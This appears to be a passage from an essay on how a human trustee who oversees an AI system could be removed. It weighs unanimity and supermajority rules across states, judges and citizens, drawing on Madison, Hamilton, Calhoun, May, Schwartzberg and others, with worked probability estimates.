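If the panel has only five judges in office, the outside office finds this on March 8 and alternates take the empty seats. If the alternates also fail to vote by April 20, the panel drops out and the other two bodies must both agree. To exclude the judges, an attacker would have to disable both the panel and its alternates without knowing how the states and citizens had voted.

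Forty days is probably too optimistic. South Korea's Constitutional Court took at least 63 days to decide each presidential impeachment after the legislature had voted. Haste would also cause mistakes, and under the all-three rule most of them would keep a bad trustee in office. If haste raised each body's chance of voting to remove a good trustee from 10% to 20%, and its chance of voting to keep a bad one from 30% to 40%, wrongful removal would rise from 0.1% to 0.8% and failed removal from 65.7% to 78.4%. A longer suspension would give the bodies more time, but it would also keep a falsely accused trustee out of power for longer.

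Choosing the new trustee takes another 50 days, during which the caretaker's limited powers continue. The deputy serving as caretaker cannot be the replacement, so it has no permanent job to gain from the complaint.

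## Is it fair that a minority can keep a trustee in office?

Under the all-three rule, four of the nine judges can return a trustee to office even if every state and every citizen on the panel voted for removal. Defenders of such vetoes say that vetoes protect minorities from majorities. Critics reply that vetoes mostly protect whoever already holds power. The debate is much older than AI, and most of it concerns legislatures and courts.

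### Protection against a majority

Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), described two ways to protect a minority from an unjust majority. A country can have an authority that doesn't depend on the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, or it can contain so many different groups that a majority is unlikely to unite for an unjust purpose. He considered the independent authority a "precarious security", because it might side with the majority or turn against everyone.

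Trustees who choose one another, as Anthropic's do, resemble the authority Madison distrusted. Removal bodies that represent different groups are closer to the arrangement he preferred. But he was wary of absolute vetoes because he feared that a president with one might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. His fear of abuse applies here, since removing an AI trustee would be extraordinary.

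In *The Federalist 65* (1788), Alexander Hamilton predicted that impeachments would divide the public into parties, and that the stronger party might win whether or not the official was guilty. In *The Federalist 66*, he defended letting the House accuse and the Senate judge because this prevented a faction in control of one chamber from persecuting an official alone. He thought the Senate's two-thirds threshold gave innocent officials all the security they could want, but it gives guilty officials the same security.

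Keeping accusers apart from judges takes only two bodies, and the three-body example does not fully achieve it. In the timetable above, the three judges on call who freeze the trustee's powers later vote on removal with the rest of the panel. If they stood aside, all six remaining judges would have to agree to remove the trustee, so alternates should take their places.

Hamilton also opposed leaving impeachments to the Supreme Court. He thought a court that small might lack the courage to acquit someone whom the people's representatives had accused, and that the public might not accept an acquittal. Four judges who overruled 193 governments and 150 citizens would have the same difficulty. Even if they were right about the trustee, they would need to publish very convincing reasons.

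### Calhoun's veto

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, made the most thorough case for giving each major interest a veto, and he made it to protect slavery. According to Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell*, he tried to define democracy as protection for a minority, specifically the South, and the Confederate constitution later embodied his theories.

In *A Disquisition on Government* (1851), Calhoun argued that people feel their own interests more strongly than other people's, so rulers will abuse their power unless someone can stop them. Elections make rulers answer to the majority, but the majority can still oppress everyone else. Separate branches of government don't help if the same majority controls them all. Calhoun concluded that each major interest needs its own institution that can block the others. He called agreement among all of them a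 "concurrent majority" and expected the vetoes to force compromise.

Calhoun's point about separate branches resembles what Levinson and Pildes later argued about parties, and it holds whatever one thinks of his purpose. But his choice of who should have a veto fails his own test. He wanted one for any group that government might affect "unequally and injuriously". Enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population, met that description better than anyone, yet he offered them nothing, and a veto for slaveholders let them go on harming the people they enslaved.

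Separated from its original purpose, Calhoun's argument still supports giving power to the people a trustee could hurt, but it doesn't obviously support letting them veto a removal. Calhoun wanted every interest's consent "either to put or to keep the government in action". If the trustee is the one who governs, any group should be able to end the trustee's power, as it could if all three bodies had to agree to renew a term. Requiring all three to agree to a removal instead lets any one group keep the trustee in power against the wishes of the rest. Calhoun's reasoning would favour that requirement only where removal is itself the likely abuse, for instance because a bloc of governments wants to take over the AI system.

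### What agreement costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied how many people should have to agree to a collective decision. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, they imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces external costs, C, which are the harm from other people's decisions, and decision costs, D, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As the number who must agree, k, rises, decision costs rise and external costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity because anyone can then refuse a harmful decision. The best rule minimizes C(k) + D(k).

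The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise fastest near unanimity. When a group needs only some of its members, it can ignore one who demands too much and ask someone else. When it needs everyone, each member can hold out for a larger share of the benefit. In the three-body example, the assembly can reach its threshold without 64 of its states, so a single state usually has little bargaining power. But under the all-three rule no other body can replace the assembly, so a bloc of 65 states could refuse consent until the others promised that the next trustee would be its candidate.

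Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage, such as changes to property rights. Their reasoning seems to apply to removing an AI trustee, since a wrongful removal could hand a dangerous system to someone worse, perhaps permanently. But the external costs they describe come from what a group does, whereas a bad trustee does harm while the group fails to act. A unanimity rule lets each person block a removal they oppose without giving them a way to stop a trustee they fear.

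The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority is the best rule if passing an unwanted decision is as bad as failing to pass a wanted one. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for a high threshold only if removing trustees is more likely to lead to it than keeping them.

Delay also creates a different risk here. Suppose a bad trustee has a 1% chance each week of doing irreversible harm. The chance of such harm is about 6% during a 40-day case and about 68% during a case as long as Karim Khan's. An interim suspension would avoid most of that risk, but the risk would return if a bad trustee survived the vote.

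### Do votes to keep the trustee count for more?

The mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions (May, 1952, *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*).

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Decisive | Every set of votes gives a definite result, which may be a tie |
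| Egalitarian | It doesn't matter who cast which vote |
| Neutral | If everyone switched sides, the result would switch too |
| Positively responsive | If the vote is tied and one person moves towards an option, that option wins |

Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009) shows that a two-thirds rule violates only the neutrality condition. If every judge votes, each vote to keep the trustee cancels two votes for removal.

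The three-body example also breaks the egalitarian condition. Suppose all three bodies reach their thresholds for removal, and the panel of judges has exactly the six votes it needs. If one of those six judges swapped votes with a citizen who wanted to keep the trustee, the total number of votes for removal would be the same, but the trustee would stay.

In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) argue that May's condition is stricter than fairness requires. They require only that all voters have equivalent roles. Voters divided into counties of equal size meet this condition, even though swapping two of their votes could change the result. The three-body example fails even this weaker condition, because one of nine judges does not have the same role as one of 193 states. Supporters of such a rule therefore have to justify the difference by what each body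 contributes, such as the judges' ability to test evidence.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to this kind of inequality on moral grounds. In *Counting the Many*, she argues that people in a democracy should presume one another's judgements to be of equal merit, and that supermajority rules violate this presumption. One of her examples is a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but failed because it needed 60% across the province.

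Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that everyone still has one vote. It argues that a supermajority rule favours an outcome rather than a person, which is acceptable if there is a good reason for it, just as someone prone to overeating might sensibly make it harder to decide to eat. This argument is strongest when nobody can predict who will want the favoured outcome. If a government's companies profit from a trustee's decisions, its vote is predictable, and a rule that favours keeping the trustee also favours that government.

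Vetoes may not protect the people who most need protection. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. A small country harmed by a trustee would need the support of 96 other states to remove it under a simple majority, but 128 under the two-thirds rule. But a country that feared losing a good trustee would prefer the higher threshold.

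Schwartzberg allows that a bias can be justified in a few settings, including juries. Removing a trustee resembles a jury trial in that a false finding of misconduct could ruin someone's reputation. But while a defendant has a right to liberty, a trustee has no personal right to control an AI system on other people's behalf. This is another reason not to borrow the criminal standard of proof.

Schwartzberg's objection applies more to the high thresholds inside the bodies than to the number of bodies. She told Bullock and Long (2024), in *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, that important changes could require delays, repeated votes, or simple majorities of several kinds, such as a majority of the population and a majority of states. In the three-body example, removal by simple majorities would take 97 states, five judges and 76 citizens, so the earlier vote of 135 states,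 five judges and 98 citizens would remove the trustee.

But five judges could still overrule everyone else. The legal scholar Eric Posner makes a similar objection to Schwartzberg's alternatives, saying that they still favour the status quo (Posner, *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*). He is right, but simple majorities would at least prevent a trustee from staying in office when most members of every body want removal.

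### People who rely on the trustee

Posner also points out that Schwartzberg accepts some bias towards the status quo so that people can plan their lives. He adds that nearly all clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules, partly for stability. People could also make plans that depend on an AI trustee. A rival developer might agree to delay a dangerous model only because it trusted a particular trustee to do the same, and it would have less reason to agree if a new majority could dismiss that trustee a month later.

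Club members, though, accept the rules when they join and can leave if they dislike them, whereas humanity would not have joined the trust and could not leave it. The first AI trustees would probably take office before any worldwide removal body existed, and the founders or governments that chose them might also write the rule for removing them.

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) observe in *When Should the Majority Rule?* that outgoing rulers often write protections for themselves into a new constitution. In Chile's first election after Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, the opposition coalition won 22 of the 39 elected Senate seats, but nine appointed senators gave Pinochet's conservative allies a majority. An AI company's founders could similarly protect their choices from people who had no say in them.

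Stability is a weak reason to let a minority keep a trustee in office. People depend more on a trustee's decisions the longer the trustee stays, so even someone with no good claim to the post could gain this defence just by remaining in office. Much of what people rely on can also continue under someone else. A caretaker could keep services running, and a successor could be bound by existing safety agreements until the independent bodies had reviewed them.

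Levitsky and Ziblatt accept limits on majorities that protect individual rights or the democratic process, but reject limits that let a minority govern or block ordinary laws. By this standard, a trustee who can only stop people from using an AI system to rig elections has a good claim to strong protection from removal. A trustee who decides which models a company releases, and to whom, has a weaker claim because that role is closer to governing.

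Some protections for powerful minorities have been temporary, as when South Africa gave minority parties seats in the cabinet after apartheid. Similarly, the first AI trustees could be easy to remove until all three bodies had confirmed them, with a fixed deadline for doing so. This would give the beneficiaries' representatives a real choice, but it would also give hostile governments a chance to replace good trustees early on. A designer worried about that could give the trustees narrow powers at first and extend them after confirmation.

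### Who has no key?

Stateless people have no government to vote on their behalf in an assembly of states. Members of a persecuted minority may be worse off, because the government that persecutes them votes in their name. A citizens' panel could include both groups if its organisers recruited people by where they live and did not require proof of citizenship. But with 150 seats for the whole world, a group of ten million people would have about a one-in-six chance of getting a seat.

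Future generations cannot hold seats, although irreversible mistakes would affect them most. One response is to give a key to an official who speaks for them. But if all four bodies then had to agree, the chance that a bad trustee stays would rise from 66% to 76% with the error rates used earlier, so the official's veto could harm the people it was meant to protect.

It would be safer to let such an official start a case, call witnesses and request a suspension. Schwartzberg suggests that vulnerable groups could have a veto over a limited set of decisions, such as those about an Indigenous group's water rights. An advocate for future people could have a veto over a trustee's irreversible acts, such as publishing a powerful model that nobody could later withdraw. Someone would still have to choose the advocate, and future people could not dismiss one who misrepresented them. Madison's worry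 about independent authorities would apply to the advocate as well as the trustee.

### Should removal be as hard as appointment?

If three bodies must agree to remove a trustee, it seems fair to require the same three to agree to the appointment. Otherwise, someone who captured a single appointing body once could benefit for years. The table is based on the assumptions that half of all candidates are good and that each body judges candidates as reliably as it judges sitting trustees. The chance that a bad trustee survives a removal vote requiring all three bodies to agree is set at 0.657.

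| Consents needed to appoint | Good candidates rejected | Appointed trustees who are bad | Appointed trustees who are bad and would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| Two of three | 3% | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 27% | 4% | 2% |

It is dangerous to make trustees easy to appoint but hard to remove. If one body both appointed and removed trustees, about 7.5% of trustees would be bad and survive a removal vote. That is less than half the share when one body appoints and all three must agree to remove. Requiring all three to agree on both decisions lowers the share further, but the bodies would also reject over a quarter of the good candidates.

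These figures depend on the bodies making independent mistakes each time. Critics of the US Constitution doubted that senators would fairly judge officials whose appointments they had approved. Hamilton answered that senators would want those officials to do well, and would feel little attachment to people the president had picked. But elsewhere he argued against letting the same judges hear an official's impeachment and later criminal trial, because a mistake in one could lead to a mistake in the other. States and judges that had approved a trustee might likewise be slow to admit they were wrong, while a newly drawn citizens' panel would have no earlier decision to defend.

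A trustee can also become dangerous after an honest appointment, or gain powers that the bodies never considered. If three bodies approve someone to oversee a system that drafts software, they have not agreed to let that person control one that can run a company or attack a power grid. The rules could require the trustee to get approval from all three again before taking control of a much more capable system. If any of them refused, the trustee would keep only the old powers.
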